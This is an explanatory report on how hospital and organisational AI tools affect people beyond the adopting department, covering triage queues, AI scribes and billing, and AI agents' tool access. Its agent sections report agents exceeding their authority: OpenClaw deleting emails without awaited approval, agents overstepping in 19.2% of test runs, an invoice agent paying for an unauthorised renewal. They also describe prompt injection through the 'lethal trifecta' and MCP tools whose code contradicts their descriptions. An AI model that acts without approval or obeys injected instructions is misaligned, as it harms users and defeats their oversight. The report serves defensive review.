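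CHAI rates patient scheduling as medium on its scale of distance from the patient, because scheduling indirectly affects access to care. The *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026), from the nonprofit research organisation Kansas Health Institute, also treats scheduling as a moderate risk. At North Country, by contrast, a scheduling tool could qualify for the fast track if the committee considered it administrative and found that it made no direct decisions about patient care.

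The disagreement is sharper for billing. KHI puts AI that assigns billing codes in its highest tier, alongside models that predict sepsis. Read literally, North Country's rule could allow the same tool on the fast track, because coding is administrative and happens after the doctor makes the clinical decisions.

KHI insists that a qualified coder or clinician review every AI-generated code before the hospital submits it. Coding errors that overcharge Medicare or Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, can count as false claims, for which the law imposes penalties and triple damages. Suppose a coding tool adds $40 to each of 5,000 Medicare claims. The billing department sees $200,000 of extra income, but if the codes are wrong and a court finds false claims, the hospital could owe $600,000 in damages, plus penalties.

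A central committee would have reason to prevent that loss, but much less reason to object to billing codes that are lawful but favor the hospital. The insurer would pay more, and nobody on the committee is responsible for the insurer or its customers. Moving the decision from the billing department to the hospital's leadership therefore helps with the shared liability but does little to protect payers, who have to rely on contracts, audits and the law. Batchelder and Dale warn that insurers' AI may also affect hospitals, through denied claims or lower payments, whatever tools the hospitals have chosen.

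*Documentation* tools are hard to place on either side. An ambient scribe, for example, listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. KHI puts scribes in its highest tier. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest periodic checks for tools that only help with documentation and more frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions. But a note can inform a decision once someone else reads it. At Intermountain, a nurse's note about housekeeping preparing a room became, in an AI-generated summary, a statement that the care team had "cleaned the patient". The nurse who wrote the original might spot that mistake immediately, but a colleague on another ward or a coder preparing a bill would have less reason to doubt it.

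The division also fails in the opposite direction, because some clinical tools, such as the dialysis unit's dose calculator, are contained. Physiotherapy's meeting summariser could reach KHI's top tier if staff mentioned a patient by name, because that tier includes processing protected health information, but the notes would still stay in the department. For such data, KHI uses a second scale that rates the software's security, and only the most secure level is acceptable for top-tier tasks. A hospital could meet this requirement by buying one suitable summariser centrally, then let each department decide whether to use it.

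CHAI's risk tool considers more than the clinical label. Its 11 patient safety factors include "Breadth of Potential Harm" and "Integrated Error Propagation Risk", which come closer to measuring how far an AI tool's effects spread. A hospital would still have to ask who is responsible for the people affected.

### CommonSpirit and the scribe vendor

CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, was renegotiating its contract for an ambient scribe when the vendor could not meet its requirements on the use of patient data. The system's data and governance committee ended the discussion with "You're out," its chief information officer, Daniel Barchi, recalled at the conference that AHA reported on. The 25-member committee includes people from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance. By then it had rejected 17 proposed uses of AI, and its dashboard listed 260 active tools.

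A department testing a scribe would likely check the accuracy of the notes and the time doctors save, but these don't show what the vendor may do with the recordings. If the contract lets the vendor train its own models on them, the consequences extend to patients across the system and may continue after the department stops using the tool. A body responsible for all 150 hospitals can compare the terms with those of other contracts and threaten to withdraw far more business than one department could.

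Local doctors can notice data issues too, so the case does not prove that a department would have missed the problem. At North Country, physicians asked whether consent for a human scribe also covered an AI scribe that stored recordings on a vendor's servers. Their questions went to the hospital's ethics committee, which recommended informing patients, obtaining their consent, and creating the AI committee. The doctors needed a hospital-wide body to settle the issue for everyone.

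A hospital can also address a problem with data terms without having a central committee judge every scribe. KHI recommends that contracts prohibit vendors from training AI on hospital data without written authorisation, and warns that many vendors' standard terms permit such training. A central purchasing team could enforce that rule once for all departments. A clinic could then choose among vendors that had accepted it, as long as the scribe's notes had no other spillovers. CommonSpirit's experience is therefore stronger evidence for common contract rules than for central approval of each deployment.

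### AI that arrives in an update

All of these approval paths begin with a request, but a vendor can add AI to software that the hospital already owns. The electronic health record is the most important example, because almost every department uses it. North Country plans to start using Epic's record system in spring 2027. Batchelder and Dale expect Epic to have released many more AI features by then that affect both billing and clinical care.

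A hospital can't infer much about these additions from its approval of the original software. A record system that once stored bed requests might gain a feature that ranks them. The emergency department has not bought anything, so it may see no reason to fill in a form, and the IT team may regard the feature as a routine setting. The feature would still affect surgical patients in the same way as if the department had bought the bed model separately.

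Guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI covers AI embedded in other products, and North Country puts it in a separate category. KHI requires hospitals to list such features in a register and assign each a risk tier, even when the main system's licence already covers them. It also suggests sending every active vendor a one-page form within 60 days of adopting an AI policy. The form's first question is whether the product uses AI or machine learning. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to ask vendors to disclose updates, particularly updates to tools that have newly gained AI functions.

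A list of features does not show whose work they affect. The hospital could require the same request for switching on a new AI feature as for buying a new tool. For a shared record system, the request should name every department that will see or act on the output, because the IT team cannot speak for all of them. KHI warns that departments may have little power to negotiate the terms of embedded AI. The hospital as a whole may have more, and it can consider another vendor if the terms are unacceptable.

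### Hospitals without a committee

A small hospital may have few managers and no data scientist. KHI suggests assigning the work to existing roles. The chief executive approves high-risk tools, a compliance or quality manager coordinates requests and maintains the register, the IT manager checks security, and a clinical leader reviews clinical tools. One person can hold several of these roles, but the hospital should write down who does what and name a backup for critical functions.

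Under KHI's policy, a department head cannot buy an AI tool alone. The department sends the IT director a written request stating the tool's purpose, the data involved, the proposed risk tier and security level, and whether a privacy agreement is in place. For a high-risk tool, it also supplies clinical evidence, and the clinical, IT and compliance leads must sign before the final approver does. If the tier is unclear, KHI's rule is to choose the higher one and reclassify the tool later if appropriate. For low-risk tasks, such as drafting a meeting agenda without personal data, KHI allows staff to use software of any security level.

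In a small hospital, the person asking for a tool may also be the person who would normally review it. If the medical director wants a scribe for their own clinic, someone else has to do the clinical review. Outside experts can sometimes help. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* describes a programme, launched in 2024, that gives four community health centres and one community hospital access to experts from better-resourced organisations through monthly sessions on good practice and individual office hours. Such advisers can help judge a product, but the hospital has to tell them how its departments share staff and equipment.

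At a small hospital, the chief executive may be able to settle a spillover between departments by talking to two managers. That would not be enough if a triage tool led North Country to transfer more patients to the next closest hospital, about a 45-minute drive away.

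## How have hospital AI tools affected people outside the adopting department?

Most studies of hospital AI measure its effects on the staff who use it and the patients it targets. Some recent studies also have evidence about other people, such as patients whose scans the AI did not flag, family doctors who have to follow up its findings, and the insurers and patients who pay for care. This evidence is fairly good for imaging and billing but very thin for sepsis alerts.

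### Imaging triage and the scans without a flag

An imaging triage tool analyses scans before a radiologist opens them and moves suspicious ones to the front of the reading list. The FDA has cleared more than 87 such tools, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, who work at the FDA, knew of no earlier study that had measured the resulting delay for patients whose scans were not flagged.

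To see where the delay comes from, suppose one radiologist can read 10 scans an hour, averaging 6 minutes each, and 9 arrive per hour at random times. Reading times follow an exponential distribution, with many short readings and a few long ones. The radiologist is busy for a share *ρ* = 0.9 of the time. The tool flags a share *f* of the scans, and the radiologist finishes the current scan before opening a flagged one.

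1. A new scan first waits for the radiologist to finish the scan already open. With exponential reading times, an open scan has an average of 6 minutes left, however long ago the reading began. Since a scan is open 90% of the time, this part of the wait averages *R* = 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 minutes.
2. Without the tool, the new scan also waits for every scan ahead of it. By Little's law, a basic result about queues, the average number waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait *W*, and reading that many scans takes *ρW*. So *W* = *R* + *ρW*, which gives *W* = *R*/(1 − *ρ*) = 5.4/0.1 = 54 minutes.
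3. A flagged scan waits only for the open scan and for other flagged scans ahead of it. The same reasoning gives *R*/(1 − *fρ*). If the tool flags 10% of scans, this is 5.4/0.91, or about 6 minutes.
4. An unflagged scan waits for the whole backlog, which still averages 54 minutes of reading, and for any flagged scans that arrive in the meantime. Its average wait is therefore 54/(1 − *fρ*), or about 59 minutes.

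| Share of scans flagged | Average wait, flagged | Average wait, unflagged | Average wait, all scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 54 minutes | 54 minutes |
| **10%** | 5.9 minutes | 59.3 minutes | 54 minutes |
| **30%** | 7.4 minutes | 74.0 minutes | 54 minutes |

The overall average wait stays the same because the flags only change the order in which scans are read. The radiologist reads at the same pace, so the same number of scans is waiting on average, and by Little's law the average wait is also unchanged. With 10% of scans flagged, each flagged scan is read 48 minutes sooner and each of the others about 5 minutes later, and these changes cancel out because there are nine times as many unflagged scans.

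This holds only if reading times do not depend on the flag. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) notes that prioritizing shorter jobs can reduce the average wait. But if the flagged 10% of scans took 12 minutes each and the rest took 5 minutes 20 seconds, putting the flagged scans first would raise the average wait from 60 minutes to 67, even though the average reading time would still be 6 minutes.

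The delay also depends heavily on how busy the radiologist is. If only 5 scans arrived each hour, flagging 10% of them would lengthen the wait for the others from 6 minutes to 6.3, an increase small enough to approve without a committee.

Mastrianni and colleagues simulated more realistic reading lists, using published figures for how common each condition is and how accurately the tools detect it. In the simplest version, a tool flagged blocked large arteries in the brain, a cause of stroke, but no tool flagged subdural haemorrhage (bleeding between the brain and skull). When the radiologist was busy 80% of the time, the tool setting that saved stroke patients the most time delayed patients with subdural haemorrhage by up to about 15 minutes on average. Settings with more false alarms delayed them by about 50 minutes.

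Adding a second tool, this one for subdural bleeding, helped patients with that condition, with little loss to stroke patients. But patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, another urgent kind of bleed, still had no tool, and they waited much longer than they would have without any AI. If each specialty buys triage tools for its own conditions, the delay will keep shifting to patients whose specialty has not bought one.

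These results come from a model with one radiologist, and nobody has yet checked them against data from a hospital using several tools. An earlier version for a single tool did match real data. A radiology department can weigh one delay against another better than a stroke team can, because it has to read every scan on the list promptly. However, other departments treat the patients and see the consequences.

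### What hospitals have measured

Many hospital studies could not have detected this delay. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021) compared 1,829 head scans that a tool had flagged for possible bleeding in the brain with 6,894 unflagged scans at the University of Chicago. Radiologists opened flagged outpatient scans an average of 604 minutes sooner than unflagged ones, but this gap combines any gain for flagged patients with any loss for the rest. In the queue example, the same comparison would show an apparent benefit of 53 minutes, 5 of which are the delay to other patients.

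The tool's design also matters. A systematic review by Momin and colleagues, summarised in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, found that tools that reorder the worklist cut turnaround time by 43.7%, while those that only display a notification cut it by 7.6%. Reordering helps flagged patients more, so it can also delay others more. The delayed patients can include some who have the condition the tool is meant to detect. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) warned that cases the AI misses go to the end of the list and may wait dangerously long.

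Some tools may not change waiting times. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* describes a study in which reports on scans showing a brain bleed took an average of 147.1 minutes without AI and 149.9 minutes with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a tool doesn't speed up reports for the patients it targets, it probably hasn't delayed other patients' reports much.

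*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, LungIMPACT. The trial took place in five English hospital trusts and covered 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors. On randomly chosen days, the AI moved suspicious X-rays forward for immediate reporting. On the other days, staff could still see the AI's findings, but the AI did not reorder the X-rays.

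The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. However, the median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis barely changed (44 days against 46). The researchers suggest that the trusts lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. CT scans were given to 6,674 patients in one group and 6,673 in the other, so reordering the X-rays apparently did not take CT appointments from other patients.

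The trial provides less evidence about X-rays without a flag because it does not report their times separately. The lower median does not rule out delays to them, since reordering can reduce the median while the mean stays the same. The time by which three-quarters of X-rays had a report also fell, from 99 hours to 93, which makes a long delay for unflagged ones less likely. But these figures would not show a delay to X-rays from wards or emergency departments. Reports also typically took more than a day, so X-rays from days with and without reordering could have been waiting for the same radiologists at the same time.

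A triage tool can help every patient on the reading list if it is combined with software that makes reading faster. Sridharan, Png and colleagues tested such a combination, using software that drafts reports, at Changi General Hospital in Singapore (*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, 2026). Eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays without AI, then read the same X-rays with it after a four-week break. The median time to write a report fell from 2 minutes to about 32 seconds. Average turnaround fell from 711 minutes to 42 for critical X-rays and from 826 minutes to 88 for normal ones, even though the normal ones were now read last.

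The size of this gain is doubtful. The reading with AI always came second, when the radiologists had already seen the X-rays. The researchers also measured turnaround from the start of a reading session, so it partly reflects session length and does not show how long patients waited. Some gain is still plausible, because small changes in reading speed greatly affect waits in a busy queue. In the example with 10% flagged, raising the radiologist's pace from 10 scans an hour to 10.1 would cut the wait for unflagged scans to about 53 minutes, less than before the tool arrived. If checking false alarms slowed the pace to 9.9, that wait would rise to 67 minutes.

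The question to ask before approving a triage tool is therefore: *At the busiest time of day, how much longer will a scan without a flag wait, and does the tool change how long each reading takes?*

### Findings that someone else must follow up

AI that reads scans can also find things that nobody was looking for. The radiology department reports the finding, but a family doctor, a CT service or another clinic has to do something about it. LungIMPACT provides some evidence of how much work this could create. The AI and the official report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total, and experienced radiologists and radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these. They recommended some action for 4,994, or about 19% of those reviewed. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of 6,750, which appears to include 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.)

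| Recommended next step | Number of X-rays | Lung cancers diagnosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **CT scan and lung cancer team** | 672 | 232 |
| **CT scan for a lung nodule** | 559 | 52 |
| **Team for another kind of cancer** | 52 | 5 |
| **Respiratory clinic** | 488 | 11 |
| **Other hospital care** | 146 | 0 |
| **Family doctor** | 3,077 | 21 |

Most of the work would go to family doctors, who are not employed by the radiology department or the hospital. They would receive 62% of the recommendations, and few of the patients concerned turned out to have lung cancer. The CT service would receive 1,231 recommendations, almost a quarter of them for patients who were later diagnosed with lung cancer.

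These are the reviewers' recommendations, so they indicate possible demand, not appointments that took place. They also overstate what the AI alone would add, because some disagreements arose when the report mentioned something the AI had missed, and some patients would have had the same follow-up anyway. The staff writing the reports could see the AI's findings in both groups, so the trial cannot show what they would have found without it.

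Even so, a small rate can produce a lot of work across many departments. Recommendations to family doctors equalled about 3.3% of the X-rays in the trial. English family doctors request about 2.2 million chest X-rays a year, so the same rate nationwide would mean roughly 72,000 recommendations. A single radiology department would see only its own share, much as each clinic with the heart-tracing tool sees only its own two referrals a week.

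Extra follow-up can also be a beneficial spillover. In 53 of the 558 patients with lung cancer, the AI found an abnormality but the report was normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients whose AI result and report were both abnormal. Acting on the AI's findings might have led to earlier treatment for some of the 53. Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few definite reporting errors, so it is unclear how many patients could have been diagnosed earlier.

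A hospital could prepare for this work by asking who must act on each kind of finding and how many more cases a week they can handle. The radiology department can estimate the number of findings from a sample of old scans, but the people who receive the findings have to estimate their own capacity.

### Sepsis alerts and shared response teams

Hospitals use software to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some hospitals, an alert summons a rapid response team of nurses and doctors who cover many wards. When one ward installs a more sensitive alert, patients on other wards may wait longer for the team.

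Studies of such tools tend to report how well they detect sepsis, which does not show how they affect the response team. *Clinical Domain*, a book chapter on AI in medical centres, cites figures from Cleveland Clinic, which used Bayesian Health's sepsis platform in more than 760,000 patient encounters. The platform identified 46% more cases than older tools and produced a tenth as many false alerts. The figures do not include the number of calls to a response team or the time it took to reach other patients. Differences in the patients or the alert threshold may also explain part of the improvement over older tools.

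A 46% rise in genuine alerts would add to a team's workload, while a 90% fall in false ones would reduce it. Suppose the team attends every alert, and the older tool produced *T* genuine alerts and *F* false ones. The new platform would produce 1.46*T* and 0.1*F*, so the team would attend fewer alerts if *F* was more than about half of *T*. But genuine alerts take longer to handle. If each takes an hour and each false alert takes 10 minutes, the team would save time only if the older tool produced more than about three false alerts for every genuine one.

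With 10 genuine alerts and 50 false ones a day, the team's work would fall from about 18 hours to about 15, leaving more time for other wards. With 10 genuine alerts and 10 false ones, it would rise from about 12 hours to 15. The same software could therefore relieve the team in one hospital and overload it in another. To find out which to expect, a reviewer should ask: *How many hours of the response team's time will the alerts take on each shift, and which patients will wait while the team attends them?*

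### AI scribes and who pays for the visit

AI scribes can affect people outside the hospital. US doctors bill most office visits at one of five levels, with higher levels for longer or more complex visits, and the written note supports the choice of level. Fuller notes from an AI scribe can justify a higher level. The insurer then pays the doctor's employer more and may pass the cost on.

Patients can also pay directly. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health notes that visits billed at higher levels come with higher copays, the patient's fixed share of the bill. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* quotes a warning that this billing also raises costs for members of high-deductible plans, who pay for much of their care themselves, and eventually raises everyone's premiums.

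The clearest published comparison comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.2 million visits to 1,565 doctors between January 2023 and April 2025. It uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in billing among the 698 doctors who adopted an AI scribe with the change among those who did not. It measures billing in relative value units (RVUs), the points Medicare uses to set payments.

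Doctors with an AI scribe billed 0.04 more relative value units (RVUs) per visit and 1.81 more per week. Part of the weekly increase came from seeing 0.80 more patients a week, which benefits patients who would otherwise have waited for an appointment. At Medicare rates, the extra billing was worth $3,044 per doctor per year, or about $2.1 million across the 698 doctors. Insurers did not deny a larger share of claims.

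The doctors chose whether to use a scribe, so those who did may have differed in ways that also affected their billing. Billing trends were similar before adoption, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The researchers also could not tell whether the extra RVUs came from more services, more accurate records or *upcoding* (billing at a higher level than the care justifies).

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) found a much larger effect at an academic health network with six hospitals. The network gave 1,868 doctors access to the scribe Abridge at different times, so the study could compare doctors who had access with those still waiting for it. Access led to five or six more visits per doctor each month and about three more at the top two billing levels. Work RVUs, which measure the doctor's own contribution, rose by about 35 a month.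 The paper describes this as 21% of the earlier average of 226.8, but 35 is about 15% of that average.

Aslim and colleagues conclude that the increase reflects care doctors delivered, because fuller notes capture work they previously left out. That is possible, but the results do not establish it. The paper values a short, simple visit at 1.3 work RVUs and a long, complex one at 2.8. Even if all six extra visits were long and complex, and three existing visits moved from the lower value to the higher one, the gain would be only about 21 work RVUs. The other 14 must come from something else, such as procedures or higher billing for other services. Abridge provided administrative support for the study.

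Insurers favour a less charitable explanation. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed hospital admissions from April 2022 to March 2025 for Blue Cross and Blue Shield, a group of US health insurers, looking for diagnoses that became more common without a matching change in treatment. At hospitals where the recorded rate of anaemia after childbirth had grown by at least 30%, the rate rose from 4.0% of maternity admissions to 12.3%, while blood transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. The researchers estimate that the extra diagnoses cost $22 million.

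An audit at one hospital system with unusually fast growth found that fewer than 20% of the maternity cases it examined met the clinical criteria for this anaemia. This is stronger evidence of overbilling than the national trend because the auditors checked the diagnoses. But the audit covered one extreme case, and an insurer ran it.

The national figures are also consistent with other explanations. Wennberg and colleagues selected the hospitals because their rates had grown. Those hospitals started well below the 7.9% recorded elsewhere, so some may have been catching up. Mild anaemia often needs iron tablets but no transfusion, so better records of mild cases would not increase transfusions. Most importantly, Wennberg and colleagues did not measure which hospitals used AI. They inferred a connection because scribes and automated coding tools spread during the same period.

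Trilliant Health, a data company, studied office visits in six large health systems that had adopted AI scribes. According to HLTH (2026), the share of new-patient visits billed at the top two levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points in all six. However, the data run from 2018 to 2024, and the rules for choosing a billing level changed in 2021. Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI enabled scribing* treats the influence of scribes on billing as an open question for policymakers.

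Estimates of the total cost also differ. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) reports that Blue Cross and Blue Shield's data partner attributed $2.3 billion of extra spending over three years to AI-enabled coding. It also quotes a provider expert who attributes the increase to more accurate records. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports a later Blue Cross and Blue Shield estimate of $942 million through 2025. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) cites a gain of $1,004 per provider per month at one health system, about four times the UCSF figure.

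AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) responds that other changes have contributed to the rise and that insurers themselves upcode. It cites a 2025 finding by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. The complaint about insurers may be fair, but it does not show whether hospitals' bills are accurate.

The two sides disagree less about whether billing has risen than about whether the earlier bills were too low or the new ones are too high. Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers all say in private that "it's quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity".

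Suppose a clinic adopts an AI scribe, and 100 of its 1,000 monthly visits are then billed one level higher, at an extra $40 each. The clinic may have been undercharging before because its notes left out real work, or it may be overcharging now because the old level was correct and neither the care nor its complexity has changed. Insurers and patients pay $4,000 more a month in both cases, so a reviewer can identify the effect outside the clinic without first deciding which billing level is correct.

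A department that wants an AI scribe to reduce paperwork may not think about billing, but *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and the "coding arms race", describes how vendors increasingly sell the tools as a source of revenue. Before approving a scribe, the hospital should ask who will pay if more visits move to higher billing levels, and whether an independent coder who heard the visit would choose the same level. The coder should not report to anyone whose budget gains from higher billing, which may rule out the hospital's own finance department.

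## How far can an AI agent's effects reach through its tools?

An AI agent can change records, send messages or make payments directly, whereas triage tools and scribes mostly affect people through someone who acts on their output. An agent's effects can therefore reach any system its tools can access, including systems whose owners don't know about the agent.

### Reachable surface, blast radius and maximum completed effect

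OpenAI's August 2026 guide to agent security defines three measures of how far an agent's effects could spread. The *reachable surface* is everything the agent could open, do or connect to with the access it has, including any outside address to which it could send information. The *effective blast radius* is the harm that could still happen with the security controls working. The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

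Suppose an agent prepares payments, the payment system rejects any above $500, and a manager has to approve each one. The reachable surface includes the payment system and everything the agent can read there. The effective blast radius includes a wrong payment of $500 that the manager approves by mistake. For payments, the maximum completed effect is only a request waiting for the manager's approval.

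The maximum completed effect is the best measure for deciding on local approval, because a unit that approves an agent allows it to do everything up to the next independent decision. Using the reachable surface would send too many agents to higher review, since it includes actions that another department still has to allow. The effective blast radius is more useful for deciding how strong the controls should be.

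The measure needs two adjustments for this purpose. First, the guide focuses mainly on decisions being independent of the agent, but a manager in the owning unit may share the unit's reasons to overlook other people. A decision about another department's system should therefore belong to that department. Second, "most consequential outcome" suggests a single dramatic event, but an agent can do as much damage by repeating a small mistake, so a reviewer should count all the damage that could build up before anyone checks.

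A worst case may be very unlikely. Any agent that can send email could in principle send something disastrous, so if every remote possibility required a committee, no such agent would be contained. But the unit uses the measure only to identify whose consent it needs, and it can often reduce the worst case by limiting what the agent can do.

### Tracing what an agent can reach

A reviewer can find the maximum completed effect, and the people who should agree to it, in five steps:

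1. List the agent's tools, credentials, data sources and destinations. A credential is a password, key or token that opens a system. Include any credential stored where the agent can read it, even if nobody meant the agent to use it.
2. Follow each item to the systems it opens. If another agent acts on what this one writes, follow that agent's tools too.
3. Remove only the effects that an enforced control blocks. A payment system that rejects large payments is an enforced control, but an instruction telling the agent not to make them is not.
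4. Find the worst outcome the agent could complete, by one action or by many, before an independent decision.
5. Name the owner of every system the agent can still reach.

If any of those owners is outside the unit, that owner must consent in addition to the local approval. Consent does not have to involve a committee. For example, an IT department could consent once to all agents that only book meeting rooms.

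The trace follows systems, so it would miss the surgical patients who wait longer because of the bed model. A unit still needs the general tests for effects on people.

### An agent that answers customers

OpenAI's examples include an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Suppose a company that sells hearing aids wants one for its support team. The team owns the inbox for customer messages. The audiology department owns the customer records, which include hearing tests, while IT runs the email system and finance runs payments.

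In the read-only version, the agent reads a message and the customer's record, then shows a summary and a draft to an employee, who decides what to send. The agent cannot change anything, but its account can open all 40,000 customer records, and whatever it reads goes to the outside supplier that runs the model. The worst outcome is that hearing tests reach the supplier, or support staff who had no reason to see them, so the team needs audiology's consent. If the agent could read only the team's own inbox, and the team's company already had a suitable contract with the supplier, the team could approve the agent without anyone else's consent.

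Next, the team lets the agent send replies, but only after an employee approves each one. By the time the employee sees a draft, the agent has already read the record. As OpenAI points out, approving the message does not undo a read of sensitive data or prevent disclosure by another permitted route. If the agent also has a web search tool, its search terms go to another company before anyone approves anything. Checking the replies comes too late to prevent this, so Audiology has to limit which records the agent can open.

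If the agent sends replies without approval, it could give one customer another's test results or promise a free replacement that the company has to honour. If it sends 300 replies a day and they are checked each evening, it could make the same mistake 300 times before the check. The warehouse might also have its own agent, which ships a new hearing aid whenever a case file contains "replacement agreed". A mistaken promise from the support agent would then lead to a shipment that nobody in the warehouse had approved.

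Finally, the team lets the agent issue refunds of up to $150 each. If finance checks the total each evening, the worst outcome is 300 refunds of $150, or $45,000. If the payment system also stops all the agent's refunds once they reach $2,000 in a day, the worst outcome falls to $2,000. Cuneo and colleagues likewise recommend that anyone deciding whether to authorise an agent consider its total exposure and the sequence of its actions, as well as each action separately.

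| Version | Worst outcome before an independent decision | Consent needed from outside the support team |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads records and drafts replies** | Hearing tests reach the model's supplier or the wrong staff | Audiology |
| **Sends each reply after approval** | The same, because approval comes after the read | Audiology, IT |
| **Sends replies by itself** | 300 wrong replies in a day, with private data or costly promises | Audiology, IT, the warehouse, and whoever may make commitments for the company |
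| **Also issues refunds** | All of the above, plus $45,000 in wrong refunds | All of the above, plus finance |

### Permission to pay and authority to commit

An agent can stay within its technical permissions and still do something that nobody authorised. OpenAI's guide gives the example of an invoice agent that tries to renew a subscription. According to the guide, an employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to someone else, and conventional software would stop because a renewal falls outside its rules. The agent, however, may infer that the renewal helps with its task and try to pay.

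A spending limit cannot distinguish paying an invoice from paying for a renewal with the same supplier. A payment system could if it required every payment to match an invoice that a person had already approved. Cuneo and colleagues describe a similar control for an imaginary bank, where a customer approves the exact payee, amount, currency and date, and the bank rejects the payment if any of these later changes.

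The accounts team's authority has limits too. If only the purchasing department may sign contracts, the accounts team cannot give an agent that power by approving its deployment. The trace should therefore record what each action would commit the organisation to, as well as which system carries it out. At the hearing-aid company, an email promising free repairs for life might cost more than any refund, even though sending it requires no payment tool.

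### Tools that are safe alone but not together

Even when each owner consents separately, they can miss a danger that arises only when the agent has all the tools at once. The best-known example is what the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* explains it for company security teams. An agent has the trifecta when it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Untrusted content is anything a stranger could have written, such as an email or a web page. A language model can follow an instruction in that content as if it came from the user, so a stranger's message could lead the agent to send private data out.

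The support agent has all three abilities once it can send replies by itself. Audiology might let it read records, because reading changes nothing. The support team might let it read incoming messages, because that is the agent's job, and IT might let it send email, as every employee does. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but none of the three owners has considered the combination.

Two ordinary tools can also cause a leak without a stranger's involvement. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to copy a settings file into a new software project and later to publish the project. The file contains a private key, so publishing the project exposes the key. The researchers observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku. Banning either tool would prevent the leak, but also a lot of normal work.

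Ten tools make 45 pairs, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A reviewer can instead mark which tools read private data, which take in untrusted content and which send anything out, then check whether the agent has all three kinds. McKerchar describes a similar "Rule of Two", under which an agent should do at most two of the following: process untrusted inputs, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. He acknowledges that many useful agents need all three. For those, the organisation could require a person to approve the outgoing step.

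The Rule of Two mainly guards against manipulation by outsiders. An agent that reads no untrusted content can still delete the wrong database, so meeting the rule does not make a deployment contained.

### What tool descriptions leave out

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. The model chooses a tool by reading its description and normally cannot see the tool's code. A reviewer who relies on the same description may trace the wrong effects if it doesn't match the code.

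*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 17,030 tools with their code. The study's automated checker found mismatches in 1,907 of them, about 11%. These tools came from 35% of the 2,214 servers (programs that supply tools). According to its description, one tool required the user to approve each order to a trading exchange, but its code submitted orders immediately. Another was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service.

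The true share may be somewhat lower, because the checker wrongly flagged 8 of the 203 sound tools in a test on 400 tools that people had checked by hand. At that rate, about 600 of the 1,907 mismatches would be false alarms, and the share would be closer to 8%. Many of the genuine mismatches also have little effect on containment, because the most common kind is a tool that does less than described. About a quarter of the reported mismatches were undisclosed side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere, and these matter most for a trace.

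Agents can also load *skills*, which are folders of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a skill can use the files, network access and credentials that the agent already has, and most of this authority is not declared in a form that users can inspect before installing the skill. A skill may list tools that the agent can use without asking, but the list does not limit the agent to those tools. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills and confirmed that 6,590, almost 10%, did more or collected more data than their task needed.

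A trace should therefore start from what the agent's account can actually do. The administrator of each system can list those permissions, and the unit can test them on dummy records.

### Checking that a control exists

An agent can act without approval even when told to wait for it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on her much larger real inbox, the agent started deleting emails without waiting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) suggests that the instruction dropped out of the model's working memory as it processed all the mail.

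The same article reports a study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. The rate in real work could be quite different because it depends on the tasks, but 19.2% is far too high for a reviewer to treat an instruction as an enforced control.

Even a control built into the software may not work. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that 2,846 of 6,137 MCP servers, or 46%, did not properly check whether a caller was authorised.

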